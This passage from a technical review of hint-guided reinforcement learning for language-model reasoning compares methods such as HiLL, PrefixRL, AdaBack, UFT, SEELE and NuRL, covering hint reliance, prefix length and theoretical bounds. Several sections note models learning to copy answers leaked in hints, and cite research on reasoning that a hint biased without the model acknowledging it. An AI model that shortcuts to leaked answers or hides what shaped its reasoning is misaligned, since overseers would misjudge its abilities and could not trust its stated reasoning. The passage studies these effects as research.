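In training, however, HiLL divides each rollout's reliance by its length before averaging, because longer rollouts have more tokens over which reliance can build up. This makes rollouts of different lengths easier to compare, but the bound's guarantee no longer applies. If the correct rollouts in the example are 500 tokens long, a reliance of 5 becomes 0.01 per token. Putting 0.01 into the bound would give 0.5 × e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.495, implying that the model solves at least 49.5% of unhinted attempts when it really solves 1%. The per-token figure is a heuristic, so evidence for it has to come from experiments.

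### Training the hint writer

HiLL trains two models together, one to solve problems and one to write hints. The solver attempts each problem eight times without a hint. If all eight attempts fail, the hint writer, which starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes four hints.

The solver makes eight attempts with each valid hint, and the hint earns the reward

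$$R(x,h) = s(\hat p_h; 8)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho_c, 0)}{T}\right)$$

where p̂_h is the fraction of the eight attempts that succeed and ρ̂_c is the per-token reliance. The constant T, set to 0.3, controls how heavily the reward penalises reliance. The first factor, the probability of a mixed group, would by itself favour hints that let about half the attempts succeed, however much they gave away. The second factor, the *transfer weight*, falls from 1 towards 0 as reliance grows. It can't do the job alone, because an irrelevant hint has almost no reliance. Such a hint still earns nothing if every attempt fails, since the first factor is then zero.

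Invalid hints, such as those that give away the answer, receive a reward of −0.2. If the best hint has a positive reward, its eight rollouts replace the failed group, and the solver trains on them with the hint still in the input. The hint writer also trains with GRPO, using its four hints as the group.

Xia and colleagues give examples of hints from writers trained with and without the transfer weight. In one problem, the task is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The writer trained without the weight produced a 97-word hint that drew an extra line, gave the sides of the resulting triangle and named the theorem to apply. Half of the attempts with this hint succeeded. The writer trained with the weight produced a 27-word hint that pointed to a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, and about one attempt in eight succeeded.

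The first factor of the reward is 0.99 for the long hint and 0.66 for the short one. If the two had been compared, the short hint would have scored higher only if its reliance was lower by more than 0.12 per token.

The short hint also shows a weakness of the method. It adds that the result is "just above 25", and the diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint effectively gives away the answer. Per-token reliance may barely reflect this. Suppose the hint raised the probability of writing 25 at the end from 1% to 50% and changed nothing else in a 400-token solution. The total reliance would be 3.9, but the per-token reliance would be only 0.01 and the transfer weight would be 0.97.

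### The effect of the transfer weight

Xia and colleagues trained two solvers on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them without hints. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Solver | Before training | GRPO | HiLL without the transfer weight | HiLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

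The weight accounts for 0.9 points of HiLL's 2.7-point lead over GRPO on the Llama model, and for 1.5 of the 3.1 points on the Qwen model. Without the weight, the Llama model scored no higher with a trained hint writer than with the self-written hints of Liao and colleagues, which reached 23.9%. The weight also raised the average on two benchmarks outside mathematics, from 34.5% to 35.3% for Llama and from 49.2% to 51.0% for Qwen. On Llama, all three values of T that Xia and colleagues tried gave better results than leaving the weight out.

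The comparison between the two versions of HiLL is the most informative, because both train a hint writer and generate the extra rollouts. The comparison with GRPO is less even, because a HiLL training step took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, which had fewer all-fail groups. GRPO might have closed some of the gap if given the same computing time.

Xia and colleagues also tested the solver every 50 steps during 500 steps of training and reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy. This tends to inflate scores because the best checkpoint's score may be partly luck. Each score averages 16 attempts per problem, but that doesn't remove variation between training runs. They tested only two fairly small models, so the differences of 0.9 and 1.5 points are encouraging but could partly be due to chance.

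During training, reliance stayed low with the transfer weight and climbed steadily without it. Xia and colleagues take this and the accuracy gains as confirmation that lower reliance means better transfer. However, the weight directly rewards low reliance, so reliance is expected to stay low when it is used. Both models change during training, so reliance may have climbed without the weight because the hint writer revealed more over time or because the solver came to depend more on whatever hints it received. Scoring one fixed set of hints at every checkpoint would separate these two explanations.

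The weight also made hints shorter and reduced the number of mathematical expressions in them, on both models. In one problem, the solver must find the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The writer trained with the weight took 18 words to suggest using a parameter and then eliminating it. The other writer took 108 words to define the points and set up the equations. Short, general hints may transfer better simply because they leave more of the work to the solver. If so, a reward for brevity might work as well as the transfer weight, and testing that reward would show how much the reliance measure itself contributes.

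### Comparing accuracy with and without the hint

Measuring the fall in accuracy when the hint is removed takes only two test runs and no access to the model's probabilities. Phan and colleagues did this on MMMath, a set of mathematics problems. A model trained with the complete solution always visible scored 95.2% with the solution and 33.6% without it, a fall of 61.6 points. A model trained with their own method scored 93.8% and 38.4%, a fall of 55.4 points. Their method's fall is 6.2 points smaller, but only 4.8 of those points come from better accuracy without the solution. The other 1.4 come from worse accuracy with it. Reporting both accuracies is therefore more informative than reporting the fall alone.

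Phan and colleagues also shuffled the solutions and told the models to use them if helpful. Accuracy was 20.4% for the model trained with complete solutions and 25.5% for the other. Both models lost about 13 points compared with their accuracy without a hint, so the second model's lead was about the same as it was without one. Phan and colleagues nevertheless interpret its higher accuracy as better resistance to corrupted guidance.

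As with the QuestA models, part of the fall may not come from training. *H²R* (2026) tested eight models on questions that build on two earlier sub-questions. Without further training, showing the models the correct solution to one sub-question raised accuracy by 2.8 to 13.8 points, and showing them the solution to the other raised it by 0.7 to 17.4 points. Measuring the effect of hinted training therefore requires comparing the fall after training with the fall before it.

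Another useful check is to give the model a hint from a different problem, which shows whether the hint's content matters or just the presence of extra text. Yang did this on 116 physics problems. A description of the problem's set-up raised the share of problems with at least one scoring answer in four attempts from 34.5% to 57.8%, while a description from a different problem raised it by only 1.7 points.

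Even with a baseline, the result can depend on whether hinted and unhinted success are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose training raises unhinted success from 1% to 2% and hinted success from 50% to 90%. The difference grows from 49 to 88 points, but the ratio of hinted to unhinted success shrinks from 50 to 45. Dependence on the hint therefore appears to increase by the first measure and decrease slightly by the second, while the model has become twice as likely to solve the problem unaided.

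*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses only accuracy without hints to argue that models learn general strategies instead of shortcuts that need the hint. A model trained with gradually withdrawn hints averaged 62.6, compared with 60.8 for one trained with fixed hints. But dependence on the hint would predict a lower score after training with fixed hints. Without matching scores from tests with hints, the comparison can't show how much either model depends on them.

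In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) saw training reward rise while accuracy without hints stalled, as Phan and colleagues did. They propose a measure called *affinity*, which is high when most of an update stays within the limits on policy change and the remaining changes are consistent in size. Affinity can warn of unstable training, but it doesn't compare success with and without the hint, so a model could learn a shortcut smoothly and still have high affinity.

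Limits on response length can also distort unhinted accuracy. Yang tested a released QuestA model on 276 competition problems without hints and found that its accuracy was only about 3 points higher than before training. The model finished 63% of its attempts within 24,000 tokens, compared with 93% before training, which lowered its accuracy by about 17 points. But its finished attempts were correct more often, which raised its accuracy by about 19 points. Part of this increase arises because easier problems are more likely to be finished. On problems that both versions nearly always finished, accuracy rose by about 11 points. A test with a different token limit could therefore give a quite different estimate of how much the model learned.

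Hint reliance also may not match the fall in accuracy when the hint is removed. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with or without a hint, but the hint makes it use a method that appears in only 1% of its unhinted successes. Accuracy doesn't fall without the hint, but the reliance is log 100 = 4.6, and the bound implies only that unhinted success is at least 0.5%. If the hint leaks the answer, accuracy may collapse without it even though per-token reliance is small, because the hint affected only the last few tokens.

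Neither measure shows whether the model has learned the content of the hint. To find out, Yang had another language model read the rollouts and check whether they established the hint's claims about the physical set-up. On 59 problems that the model began to solve with the hint, correct hinted rollouts established 62 of the 68 claims checked. Unhinted rollouts from late in training established only 12 of 57. This check can err in the other direction, because a correct solution by another route doesn't have to contain those claims.

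## Hint length: more rewarded attempts, less left to learn

A longer prefix makes success more likely but leaves the model less of the solution to find. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model finds each one with probability 0.5, and one wrong step makes the attempt fail. If a hint supplies the first i steps, the model succeeds with probability 0.5^(10−i). The table lists this probability and the probability that a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs for a learning signal.

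| Steps supplied | Hinted success | Probability that the group is mixed | Steps still practised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |

When the hint supplies nine steps, a group of attempts is over 120 times as likely to be informative as when it supplies none, but the model practises only the last step.

To see what happens to the other steps, let q_j be the probability that the model gets step j right when the earlier steps are right. With the first i steps supplied, hinted success is

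$$J_i = \prod_{j=i+1}^{10} q_j$$

The probabilities q₁ to q_i don't appear in this product, so its derivative with respect to each of them is zero. The training loss also omits them, because it sums log-probabilities only over tokens the model wrote, and the prefix is part of the input. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, explicitly masks the prefix so that its tokens contribute no gradient.

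Suppose the hint supplies the first seven steps, and training makes the model certain to get the last three right but leaves its chance on each of the first seven at 0.5. Hinted success reaches 100%, while unhinted success rises eightfold, from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. The model still fails more than 99% of the time without the hint, and only 6% of its unhinted groups are mixed. Training with nine steps supplied instead could at most double unhinted success, to about 0.2%.

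The example is too pessimistic in some ways. It gives each step a separate probability, but a real model uses the same weights for every step, so practising algebra in step nine may improve the algebra in step two. A real model can also go back and correct a mistake, and many problems can be solved in more than one way.

The assumption that every step is equally hard is also unrealistic, and dropping it makes the problem worse. On five hard problems in *Reuse your FLOPs*, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, such as the point where one solution introduced a lemma of Erdős, and then jumped sharply. In the prime-factor problem, the key step would be ruling out the small primes.

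Suppose the model finds step four with probability 0.001 and every other step with probability 0.9. With three steps supplied, hinted success is 0.0005 and 0.4% of groups are mixed. With four, hinted success is 0.53 and 99% of groups are mixed. The signal goes from almost nothing to almost the maximum when the hint includes step four, the step that made the problem hard.

### Training on a narrow range of lengths

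If the opening steps could improve only through direct training, a model trained only on long prefixes would never get better at them. The PrefixRL paper tests this with a Llama-3.1-8B model first fine-tuned on long reasoning examples. The prefixes came from the model's own correct solutions, collected by sampling until an attempt succeeded. Each run trained the model only on prefixes within a chosen range of lengths, then tested it at every length, including no prefix at all.

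When the band included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first at lengths near the band, then at shorter lengths, and eventually without a prefix. This is *back-generalization*, an improvement on the unhinted problem after training only on versions that include a prefix. When the band contained only very long prefixes, the improvement spread more slowly, but accuracy without a prefix had measurably improved by about 800 steps, twice the length of the main training runs.

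Some of this gain comes from finishing more of the attempts that reach the later steps unaided. In the ten-step example, the model sometimes reaches step eight without a hint, so mastering the last three steps raises its unhinted success eightfold. *Reuse your FLOPs* argues, based on separate experiments that tracked the model's strategies, that back-generalization also changes how the model begins a solution.

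The researchers attribute the slow transfer from very long prefixes to training on the end of a solution, when an unhinted attempt has to start at the beginning. Very long prefixes could also slow learning more simply, by making the remaining work so easy that most groups consist entirely of successes. The two explanations call for different remedies. The second would apply less to problems that stay hard near the end, so comparing runs with the same hinted success rate but different prefix lengths would help separate them.

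Transfer was weaker when the prefixes came from another model family. With prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training on a moderate range of lengths still improved the Llama model's unhinted accuracy, but training mostly on long prefixes produced only limited transfer, even after 800 steps. The researchers suggest that such prefixes put the Llama model in positions it would rarely reach on its own, and they recommend covering a broad range of lengths.

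The paper's main experiments trained on each original problem along with three prefixed versions, whose prefixes were cut at random between 40% and 80% of the way through the solution. A quarter of the training problems therefore had no prefix. One of the paper's proofs shows that any policy that maximises success on this whole mixture also maximises unhinted success, assuming that the reference solutions are correct and that a single policy could produce all of them. Without the unprefixed problems, this conclusion could fail. For example, the policy that masters only the last three of ten steps always succeeds when given the first seven, but it solves less than 1% of unhinted attempts.

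### Learning a solution from its end

Long prefixes are more useful if they get shorter as the model improves. In the ten-step example, the model first receives nine steps and gets step ten right half the time. Once it has mastered step ten, the prefix shrinks to eight steps. The model now has to write steps nine and ten, but it almost always gets step ten right, so it again succeeds about half the time. After ten such stages, each starting with a success rate of about 0.5, it can write the whole solution.

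In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) describe this as replacing one search with success probability pⁿ by n searches, each with probability about p. With p = 0.5 and n = 10, a first success takes an average of 1,024 attempts without hints and 20 with them, two at each of ten stages. With n = 30, the averages are about a billion and 60. Mastering a step requires many successes, which adds attempts at that stage but doesn't multiply the attempts needed at the others. The total therefore grows polynomially with solution length instead of exponentially.

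The idea comes from Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). They trained an agent on an Atari game in which rewards are rare, starting every episode from a state in one recorded demonstration. In a toy environment, they showed that the running time of standard methods grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards, but only quadratically with these restarts. Their agent scored 74,500 on the Atari game, higher than any previously published result.

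Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, likewise started an agent near the end of a demonstration and moved the starting point back during training. They tested this in large grid worlds and in Pommerman, a four-player game. *DiscoDemo* (2026) uses a similar method for robots. Each of its 20 demonstrations has its own starting point, which moves earlier once at least nine of the ten most recent episodes from that point succeed. When the robot can succeed from the first step of half the demonstrations, training switches to ordinary starting states.

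A game emulator can restore a state exactly, so the agent faces the same situation whether it played to that point or started there. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and a prefix recreates that state only if it sits where the model's own answer would be. If the prompt instead presents the steps as a partial solution to build on, the model can distinguish hinted attempts from unhinted ones. What it learns from the hinted attempts may then not apply when it has written the same steps itself.

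### What the theory proves

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove a formal version of the argument. They treat problem solving as a tree in which the model chooses among B branches at each of H steps and receives a reward only at the end. For any reinforcement learning algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must explore at least B^H/4 endings to reach a 50% success rate. If K endings are correct, the figure becomes B^H/(4K). With hints, their method needs at most a constant times

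$$\frac{B\,H^5(\log B)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

endings, where Δ is the gap between the reward for a correct ending and the next best reward. In their experiments Δ was 0.9, because a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1.

The theorem is of little use for short solutions because the fifth power is so steep. With two branches and ten steps, the lower bound without hints is only 256 endings, while H⁵ alone is 100,000. At 50 steps, the lower bound is about 3 × 10¹⁴ and H⁵ is about 3 × 10⁸.

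*Reuse your FLOPs* proves a similar separation for a hidden string of H bits. The policy chooses one bit at a time and earns a reward only if the entire string is correct. If the string is random and standard reinforcement learning makes M attempts, the chance that any of them earns a reward is at most M/2^H. For 30 bits and a million attempts, that is less than 0.1%.

PrefixRL has the correct string as a reference solution and starts from points all along it. After T updates with N attempts each, its average success rate falls short of perfect by at most a constant times

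$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. D is the KL divergence between the reference and the starting policy, and |F| is the number of functions that the algorithm considers as estimates of future reward. For a policy that begins by guessing each bit, D is at most H log 2. The exponential dependence on H therefore disappears, as long as log |F| doesn't bring it back.

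The algorithm in this proof differs from the one in the experiments. It learns to estimate future reward, and the proof assumes that its candidate estimates include the correct one for every possible policy. It also samples starting points uniformly along the reference, including the beginning, whereas the experiments used a few fixed prefixes. Half the time, it takes the reference's next step instead of the policy's. The algorithm therefore collects evidence about the correct choice at every step and doesn't need back-generalization to learn the early ones. The paper acknowledges that its theory doesn't explain back-generalization.

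A learner could also get full reward immediately by copying the hidden string from the reference, so the result shows an advantage for PrefixRL over reinforcement learning without hints but not over imitation.

Amani and colleagues designed a task that defeats imitation too. The input is a sequence of 16 bits, X₁ to X₁₆. At each step, the model writes a bit Y_i, which can be either 0 or 1, and then a bit Z_i that must satisfy

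$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i$$

where Z₀ = 0 and ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Random guessing produces a valid output about once in 65,000 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never sees a reward. Imitation has a different problem. Each Z_i depends on a combination of three bits, and a small set of examples doesn't allow a network to find which three.

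Suppose the prefix supplies everything except the last step. The model guesses a valid ending about half the time, and it can earn a reward with either value of Y₁₆ as long as it changes Z₁₆ to match. Comparing these successes shows that Z₁₆ depends on Y₁₆, which leaves only two bits to identify. The model couldn't have learned this by copying a single reference solution, which contains only one value of Y₁₆. It then repeats the process one step earlier.

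Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples of this task. The model learned it in under 700 iterations with their method, AdaBack, which shortens the prefix for each problem as the model improves. With imitation followed by reinforcement learning, its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount for a correctly formatted answer. With R3, an earlier method that mixes all prefix lengths throughout training, its reward reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

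The difference was much smaller on mathematics written in ordinary language. The table gives percentage accuracy for Llama base models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and model size | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | R3 | AdaBack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 1B | 7.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 63.7 | 72.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
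| MATH, 1B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| MATH, 3B | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| DeepScaleR, 1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepScaleR, 3B | 6.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

AdaBack beat reinforcement learning alone in every row, but R3 was slightly ahead on GSM8K, the easiest of the three. Amani and colleagues point out that GSM8K solutions break cleanly into lines, which suits R3's way of cutting them into steps. They also think these problems have too few steps for the order of training to matter much. Consistent with this, when they joined pairs of GSM8K problems into longer ones, reinforcement learning alone scored 0.0% at both sizes, while AdaBack reached 8.5% and 49.2%. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning, a simpler method, achieved most of that gain, reaching 6.9% and 42.7%.

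AdaBack made no difference when the model could already solve nearly all the training problems. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, for example, reached almost perfect training reward on MATH within a few hundred iterations with or without prefixes.

### Training the supplied steps as well

Another way to deal with the untrained opening steps is to imitate them. UFT, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning for the steps that the model writes and adds an imitation term for the steps that the hint supplies:

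$$\beta\sum_{j=1}^{i} \log \pi(\text{step } j \mid x, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } j-1)$$

In the ten-step example, the imitation term gives q₁ to q_i a positive gradient, where they previously had zero. The constant β sets the gradient's strength. As the hint shrinks, the imitation term covers fewer steps, and with no hint only reinforcement learning remains.

Liu and colleagues trained models separately on an arithmetic puzzle, MATH and a logic puzzle, then averaged their accuracy across several benchmarks. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 3.25% with reinforcement learning alone, 7.28% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and 9.45% with UFT. For Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding figures were 32.15%, 17.34% and 30.93%. The imitation term helped the smaller model much more than the larger one, which did no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

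Liu and colleagues also tried the same gradually shortened hints without the imitation term. For small models, this did worse than imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and on Llama-3.2-1B it did worse than imitation alone. Taking over at earlier and earlier points in the solution evidently didn't teach these models enough about the opening steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge. A rollout's reward indicates only whether the answer was right, which makes it a slow way to learn a fact or technique the model has never seen.

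This is compatible with the case against imitation in *Reuse your FLOPs*. In that paper, imitating correct solutions before reinforcement learning made the model's output much less varied, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts fell after about 100 iterations. That model was larger and could already produce the solutions, though very rarely, so it had less to gain from copying them.

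### Aiming for half the attempts to succeed

To shorten hints as the model improves, AdaBack adjusts the share of the solution it reveals for each problem. It draws this share at random between a lower and an upper limit, which start at 0% and 100%. If the average reward falls below a threshold such as 0.5, that share becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to 0%. For example, if the reward is below the threshold on the first draw, with 60% revealed, the next draw is between 60% and 100%. If the reward then reaches the threshold with 80% revealed, the following draw is between 0% and 80%. In a very large dataset, each problem comes up too rarely for its own limits to be useful, so AdaBack has to rely on averages across problems.

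Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, give a mathematical reason for aiming at one half. Let a be the probability of success on a problem, and let β now be the weight of the penalty for changing the policy. They show that the improvement from a single update is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,a(1-a)$$

The best possible step under the penalty improves the objective by gᵀF⁻¹g/(2β), where g is the gradient of a and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's output. A single rollout's reward is an unbiased estimate of a with variance a(1 − a), so the Cramér–Rao inequality implies that gᵀF⁻¹g can't exceed a(1 − a). This bound is 0.25 at a = 0.5, 0.09 at a = 0.1 and 0.0099 at a = 0.01.

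Their method, SEELE, divides the rollouts for each problem into several rounds. The first round on a new problem reveals nearly the whole solution. After each round, SEELE fits a curve to the success rates so far and uses it to choose the length at which it predicts 50% success. The curve comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a test question:

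$$f(r) = b + \frac{1-b}{1+e^{-k(r+\mu)}}$$

Here r is the share of the solution revealed, b is the chance of guessing correctly, k controls how sharply success rises with r, and μ reflects the model's ability. If b = 0, the model succeeds 50% of the time at r = −μ. As μ rises from −0.7 to −0.4 with training, the hint needed for 50% success shrinks from 70% of the solution to 40%.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, SEELE scored an average of 10.0 points higher than GRPO and 3.8 points higher than the best earlier method that combined reinforcement learning with reference solutions. But SEELE also trains the model to imitate the supplied steps, as UFT does, so these results don't show how much the choice of hint length contributes.

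When the input contains a hint, a is the success rate on the hinted problem, so the bound concerns only hinted success. In the ten-step example, the bound is highest with nine steps supplied, when the model practises only one. A crude alternative is to multiply the probability of a mixed group by the number of steps still practised. This gives 1.1 with five steps supplied, 2.0 with seven, 1.8 with eight and 1.0 with nine, so the best starting length by this measure is seven, where only one attempt in eight succeeds. This measure doesn't predict transfer either, because it counts practice on every step equally and ignores what the model learns about the steps it doesn't write.

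Aiming for half can still work well over a whole training run. If all steps are equally hard, the prefix shrinks each time the model learns another step, so the model eventually trains on every step.

This can fail in the version with one very hard step. With four steps supplied, the model starts at 53% success. As it masters the later steps, success approaches 100% and the rule shortens the prefix. But removing step four drops success to about 0.1%, so the rule restores that step. The model then succeeds in nearly every attempt with step four supplied and in almost none without it, so neither kind of attempt produces much signal, and the model gets almost no practice on the hard step.

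Cutting the prefix in the middle of a step can help a little. In the prime-factor problem, a prefix might end after showing that 2 never divides n² − n + 11, leaving the model to extend the argument to 3, 5 and 7. That is useful practice, but the model still doesn't have to think of checking the small primes. POPE chooses the shortest prefix that produces a success, which leaves the model as much work as possible but has the same limitation. If no attempt succeeds until the prefix contains the key idea, the model can learn to come up with that idea only through back-generalization, imitation, or a rare success without the hint.

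## What the hint reveals: answers, partial steps or general advice

The length of a hint is a poor guide to how much work it leaves. For the prime-factor problem, two possible ten-word hints are "Find out which small primes can never divide the expression" and "The smallest value that works is 17,303. Solve for n." After the first, the model still has to work out nearly the whole solution, while after the second it only has to solve a quadratic equation.

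### Four kinds of hint

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of hint that reveal different amounts about the solution. Its method, NuRL, needs only a question and its correct answer, because the model writes the hints itself. The table shows an example of each kind for a word problem about coloured balls given to three football teams. The question is what percentage of all the balls are yellow balls of type A, and the answer is 14.35%.

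| Hint | How it is made | Content for this problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract cue | The model explains why the answer is right, then condenses the explanation into its core idea | Divide the number of these balls by the total for all teams and multiply by 100 |
| Partial steps | The model writes a solution, and only the first quarter of the steps remains | There are 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls |
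| Explanation | The model justifies the answer in full | Every step, ending in 14.35% |
| Answer | The prompt gives the answer and warns the model not to accept it blindly | 14.35% |

Abstract cues gave the highest accuracy on unhinted tests, followed closely by partial steps, then explanations, then the bare answer. When the prompt contained the answer, the model learned to repeat it instead of reasoning, despite the warning.

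Chen and colleagues conclude that the more of the answer a hint discloses, the worse the result. Their ranking better supports a narrower conclusion, that hints containing the final answer do worse than hints without it. The two clearly weaker kinds both contain the final answer, and the two that don't had similar results. The cue and the partial steps are also hard to rank by how much they disclose. In the football problem, the cue outlines the whole method, while the partial steps give one number and don't mention the other teams. Which leaves more work depends on whether the model has difficulty with the method or the arithmetic.

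Training also uses the explanations differently from the other hints. Chen and colleagues describe replacing failed rollouts with them, which would make the explanations examples to learn from instead of text in the prompt. This difference may partly explain why the explanations did poorly.

### When NuRL gives a hint

NuRL trains with ordinary GRPO until training reward and validation accuracy have stopped improving for more than ten steps. From then on, the model first attempts each problem eight times without a hint. If all eight attempts fail, NuRL samples eight new ones, seven with the abstract hint added to the end of the question and one without it.

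Including an unhinted rollout in each group preserves the learning signal. If the cue raises the success rate to 90%, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts in a fully hinted group succeed, which leaves nothing to learn from. Replacing one of them with an unhinted rollout, which will almost certainly fail, gives nearly every group both successes and failures.

In this design, when the seven hinted rollouts succeed and the unhinted one fails, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65. If the loss scores each rollout on the prompt that produced it, the only direct training on the unhinted problem is a strong push away from one failed attempt, which doesn't show the model what to do instead. If the hint is the answer, the design would also keep reinforcing copying, because the unhinted failure gives the seven copied answers a positive advantage. If all eight rollouts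 copied the answer, their rewards would be equal and there would be no update.

Chen and colleagues tested the timing of the hints on Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The last row shows results for GRPO without hints.

| When the model sees abstract cues | MATH 500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
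| From the start, on every problem | 53.41 | 24.84 |
| From the start, on all-fail groups only | 56.06 | 27.63 |
| After GRPO stops improving, on every problem | 53.09 | 26.62 |
| After GRPO stops improving, on all-fail groups only | 58.04 | 28.28 |
| Never | 56.92 | 27.98 |

Three of the four schedules did worse than GRPO. Even advice that reveals no answer lowered the model's MATH 500 score by up to 3.8 points when it came with every problem. Hint content therefore only partly explains NuRL's gains.

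### How much NuRL gains

The main experiments trained three models on about 8,300 mathematics and science problems. The next table compares GRPO with NuRL, whose cues come from either the model itself or OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. The main set has six benchmarks, and the hard set has seven mathematics competitions and olympiad collections.

| Model and benchmark set | GRPO | NuRL, self-written cues | NuRL, o4-mini cues |
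| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B, main | 35.87 | 37.49 | 39.31 |
| OctoThinker-3B, main | 42.63 | 44.38 | 45.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, main | 79.31 | 80.10 | 80.68 |
| Llama3.2-3B, hard | 4.01 | 4.49 | 4.00 |
| OctoThinker-3B, hard | 5.08 | 5.39 | 5.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 41.74 | 42.85 | 44.43 |

With self-written cues, NuRL's gains over GRPO on the main set are small, at 1.62, 1.75 and 0.79 points. GRPO alone raised Llama's average by 22.3 points, and nearly half of the further 1.62 comes from a single benchmark of 250 questions about dates. In NuRL's favour, it sampled eight rollouts per problem and added eight more only if all of those failed, while GRPO always sampled 16.

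The gains may be small partly because general advice helps the model solve few of the problems it otherwise fails. In Qwen's training, about a third of the problems had no successful rollout at a given step, and adding cues produced a success on about 4% of all problems. Some of those successes might have come without a cue, because NuRL also gives the model more attempts. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time has a 13% chance of at least one success in seven more unhinted attempts. Comparing the cues with a second unhinted batch would show how many of the successes are due to the cues.

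Chen and colleagues also report that NuRL lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. On GPQA, the share of questions that Llama answered correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts was 63.6% after GRPO and 69.7% after NuRL. But each GPQA question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would score almost 100% on this measure. The increase may only mean that the model varies its answers more. On MATH 500, where guessing is much less useful, neither method raised the figure, but it was already 96.4% before training.

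### Reasoning towards a known answer

To write a cue, NuRL first gives the model the answer and asks why it is correct, so the cue begins as a rationalisation. Chen and colleagues cite STaR, a 2022 method, as a precedent. In STaR, a model that fails a problem is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Reasoning that ends in the correct answer becomes a training example, with the answer removed from the prompt. This prevents the model from learning to copy the answer from the prompt, but it can still learn from bad arguments that reach the correct answer.

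Checking the final answer normally filters out many bad arguments, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong result. Suppose the reasoning is sound in 20% of attempts. Sound attempts reach the right answer 95% of the time, and unsound ones 5% of the time. Then 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or 83%, of the correct attempts are sound. If the hint gives the model the answer, unsound attempts can also reach it 95% of the time. The sound share of correct attempts then falls to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.76), or 20%, which is the same as before the check, so the check no longer gives any information about the reasoning.

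One of NuRL's self-written cues leads to the right answer despite a wrong explanation. The question is about the maximum heat that can enter a system during the electrolysis of water, and the correct option is 49 kJ. The cue correctly describes the answer as the difference between the total energy required and the useful energy, but it calls this difference energy that must be *lost* as heat, when in electrolysis the heat flows in. The cue also isn't very abstract, because two of the other options are 286 and 237 kJ, which differ by 49 kJ.

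Rationalisation is often harder to spot than this. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined reasoning that a hint had influenced without the model acknowledging it. The researchers pasted increasingly long openings of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue, and counted how often it reached the hinted answer. Across 40 problems, that rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

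A reader checking such reasoning for a false step may therefore find none. Training the model on this text as an example for the unhinted problem may also teach it to check its work less, even though it needs to check more when it doesn't have the answer.

Working back from an answer can still be sound if the model then proves the answer. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a NuRL-trained model estimated an expression at 2.9998, guessed that it was exactly 3, and proved it with a trigonometric identity.

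### General advice against partial solutions

In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang and colleagues propose HINT, a method that also replaces solution text with advice. They call any part of a reference solution an "answer-hint", even if it stops before the answer. They argue that a model given such a hint can earn its reward by completing the solution it was given, and so memorises surface patterns instead of learning the logic.

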